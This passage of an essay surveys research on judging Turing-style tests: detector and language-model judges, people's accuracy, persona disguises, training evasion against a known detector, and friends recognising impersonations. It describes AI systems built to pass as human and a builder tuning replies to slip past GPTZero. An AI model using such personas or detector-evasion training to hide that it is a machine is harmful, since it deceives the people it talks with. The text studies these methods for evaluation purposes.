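GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. Hager and colleagues suggest that the language models judged by meaning, including how coherent a conversation was, and that a well-written character can disguise a machine at that level. The character's slang evidently did less to disguise the statistical pattern of its words. But Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time, while GPTZero did so only 59% of the time, because ELIZA is not a language model and doesn't write like one. A judge who used both kinds of software might make up for the weaknesses of each.

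The people judging the persona games were right 39.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Like GPT-4 with the stories, they were responding to a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 60% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6. This would help only a judge who knew that the machine was using the persona, because without the persona people were right more often than wrong.

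Hager and colleagues also found that accuracy did not rise steadily with dialogue length. They grouped the dialogues by length, and across the groups GPTZero's accuracy ranged from 79% to 100%, GPT-5.5's from 72% to 88%, and Claude's from 59% to 86%. People stayed near chance in most groups.

This is weak evidence against the value of length because the groups contained different games. Some groups were small, and the number of persona games varied between groups. A better test would cut off every transcript after one, two and three questions and give the same judge each version.

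A program can also learn from examples. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on transcripts labelled with the right answers, and it identified the human in 78% of the pairs it hadn't seen. A program that used only the witnesses' choice of words scored 47%. DistilBERT may partly have learned to recognise the one character that appeared in so many games.

### Detectors as judges

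If software is so much better than people at this, a judge could paste each reply into a detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on a large collection of human and machine text. Pangram, a commercial program, almost never mistook one kind for the other. Its accuracy largely held on passages of fewer than 50 words, about the length of a chat message, and on text that another program had reworked to look human. The other detectors, including GPTZero, were less consistent on such text.

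Pangram was also the only one that could limit false accusations to 0.5% of human texts without missing much machine text. But these were ordinary pieces of writing, and a low error rate on them doesn't guarantee a low one when a model is playing a moody teenager. Running the detector on every message wouldn't eliminate the errors either, because someone whose style triggers it once will probably trigger it again.

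A builder who knows that the judge relies on GPTZero can buy it too, test thousands of replies against it, and train the machine on the ones that pass. Hager and colleagues list this among the risks of publishing their dataset. The judge would then need a detector that the builder hasn't seen, much as French's judge needed questions that nobody had asked before.

### Machine judges that call everybody human

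Some reports make language models look like very poor judges. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, described a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. This is probably the study in *Chatbots with personality?*, which Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz published a week later and which also involved seven chatbots. In that study, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared the chatbots' descriptions of themselves with those of 70 people, and found that people were more reliable at telling the two kinds of text apart.

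Three out of 98 is far below what random guessing would achieve. If an AI participant took part in every test, the chatbots were calling nearly everybody human. Such a judge scores close to 0% on machines and close to 100% on people. In a three-party test, the same judge would have to choose which participant was human and would be right about half the time. A tiny number of machines caught is therefore a poor measure of a judge's ability unless we also know how the judge classified real people.

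The chatbots' age explains more of the difference from the benchmark. The Mainz study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemini 2.5, Phi-3 and Orca 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed the benchmark, where they had to choose between two witnesses. The material also differed, because a self-description is a single text and the judge can't question its author.

Other judges have shown the same bias. In the Turing Hotel, the chat rooms run by Di Maio and colleagues, the AI participants also voted, but they did worse than the people and called too many of their companions human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested judges on spoken dialogues and found an average accuracy of 45% for nine AI models and 73% for people. Several of the models called most dialogues human, one leaned heavily the other way, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. People can use clues in the voice that a text test removes,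 so the gap probably overstates their advantage in text.

### Can people learn to judge?

In Jones and Bergen's games, no trait they measured, including experience with chatbots, reliably made someone a better judge. Zhao and colleagues found an effect in only one of their four comparisons: frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's responses, but not the human's. Jabarian and Imas mention studies in which AI experts recognised machine-written text, so expertise may help more than familiarity.

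Practice within the test seems to change what judges ask. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) followed middle-school pupils who chatted in groups that included AI participants on two days. Random messages fell from 38% of what the researchers coded on the first day to 9% on the second. Two kinds of message that exploited the machines' weaknesses together rose from about 16% to 40%.

Some of the pupils' methods were clever, such as asking what colour the wall was, which the AI could not know. One pupil told the others not to answer questions, so that anyone who did would stand out. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI said six, although the pupils knew that only three of the six were human. A judge in an unbounded test would have far more time to find such tricks, and could try each one on both witnesses.

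Feedback could correct a judge who reads the signs backwards, but hearing only "right" or "wrong" is a slow way to learn. Suppose a judge who always faces the same persona picks the human 40% of the time. Under the stopping rule described earlier, with a 5% chance of error, the judge would need about 130 games, or 33 hours at fifteen minutes a game, to establish that this is worse than guessing. Reading the transcripts with the answers attached should be much quicker, because the judge can see which habits belonged to the machine.

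Judges also need to know something about what machines can do, and few people did in 1991. That year, the first public Turing test of a machine took place at Hugh Loebner's contest in the Boston Computer Museum. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, reported that the organisers had first let would-be judges chat with ELIZA on a laptop that was not connected to anything. More than half of the applicants thought they had been talking to a person. Rose-Ann San Martino, who became a judge, could not tell whether her first partner was a person or a machine because she had nothing to compare it with. Judging became easier after she talked to a program that posed as a small girl, kept repeating itself and ignored her questions.

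### People who fail the test

San Martino's first partner was a human, Cynthia Clay, a writer who knew an enormous amount about Shakespeare. Ten judges each spent fourteen minutes with six programs and two people, and Clay discussed only Shakespeare's plays. On average, the judges rated her the most human of the eight, but two of them took her for a computer. Seibel thought this was probably because she seemed to know more than a person could.

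The contest's rules made that mistake easier because each witness had to stick to one topic. A judge who could have asked Clay about car repairs or last night's football would soon have found ordinary gaps in her knowledge, but more time on Shakespeare alone might only have made her look more like a machine. Clay also amused herself by giving different judges different answers when they asked for her favourite play. If the judges had compared notes, they might have thought a program was choosing the answers at random.

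Judges often mistake people for machines. AI21 Labs reported that in its two-minute online game, which had over a million players, people took human partners for bots 27% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party tests, the figure was about a third. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of people in all-human discussions believed that somebody in the group was an AI.

Wrongly accusing people does the most damage when machines are rare. Suppose one witness in ten is a machine, and judges catch 60% of machines and wrongly accuse 27% of people, as in the two-minute game. Of every 1,000 witnesses, they would accuse 60 machines and 243 people, so about four out of five of the accused would be human.

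Unlike a two-minute chat, an unlimited conversation gives a person mistaken for a machine a chance to change the judge's mind, but only if the judge is still open to persuasion. San Martino assumed that a witness was human until something showed otherwise. A judge who assumes the opposite can find signs of a machine in almost anything, including a quick answer, a slow one, good spelling, or a clumsy attempt to prove that one is human.

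### What only a friend would know

A judge who knows the human witness has an advantage that general skill can't supply. Suppose the human witness is the judge's sister, and the judge asks what the two of them ate on the last night of a holiday years ago. If she remembers such details 60% of the time and an impostor guesses them 5% of the time, a right answer multiplies the odds that the witness is the sister by 12, and a wrong one multiplies the odds of an impostor by 2.4. The earlier example required about 530 yes-or-no questions, but with the same stopping rule and error rate, this judge would need only a handful of questions like this one.

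In the Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?*, friends and colleagues picked the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. They would have needed 15 to rule out luck by the usual standard. Judges with a true accuracy of 65% would get 15 or more only about a quarter of the time, so the study was too small to show whether they have an advantage of that size.

Another ten rounds compared the machine with people who knew the researcher and were also trying to impersonate them. Judges thought the machine was the real researcher in seven. This could also be luck, but it suggests the machine was at least not much worse than a friend at impersonating the researcher. It could draw on ten years of the researcher's messages, more than most friends could recall.

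Because the rules discouraged personal questions, judges had to rely mainly on writing style, personality and whatever facts came up in the set discussion. This is a fair test of how well somebody's manner has been impersonated, but it gives little evidence about whether the person's sister would be fooled if she could ask anything.

*Who are you?* also describes the Individual Turing Test, which comes closer to that question. A volunteer supplied about ten years of private messages, which several methods used to write replies in the volunteer's place. People ranked the possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. The imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances, who could see that the replies were wrong. Further training on the messages best reproduced the volunteer's everyday chat style, while looking up relevant old messages worked better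 for opinions and preferences.

Capturing one person's views seems hard in general. In 19 studies that *Who are you?* summarises, Peng and colleagues built digital copies of people from more than 500 of each person's answers. The copies' responses correlated only weakly with those of the people they copied (0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match). A model can reproduce how a population answers and still miss how one person differs, which a friend of that person would notice.

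A judge who can recognise a friend can't necessarily tell whether a stranger is human. If the judge knows that one of the two witnesses is their sister and the other is a machine, recognising the sister also identifies the machine. If there is only one witness and it doesn't know about a holiday they took together, the judge has learned that it isn't the sister, but it could still be a human stranger.

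A machine with access to the sister's messages would know about any holiday she had written about, so the judge would have to ask about things nobody ever typed. Two strangers could also build up private memories during a test that lasted weeks. But those memories would all be in the transcript, which the machine could consult, so they would give the judge no advantage.
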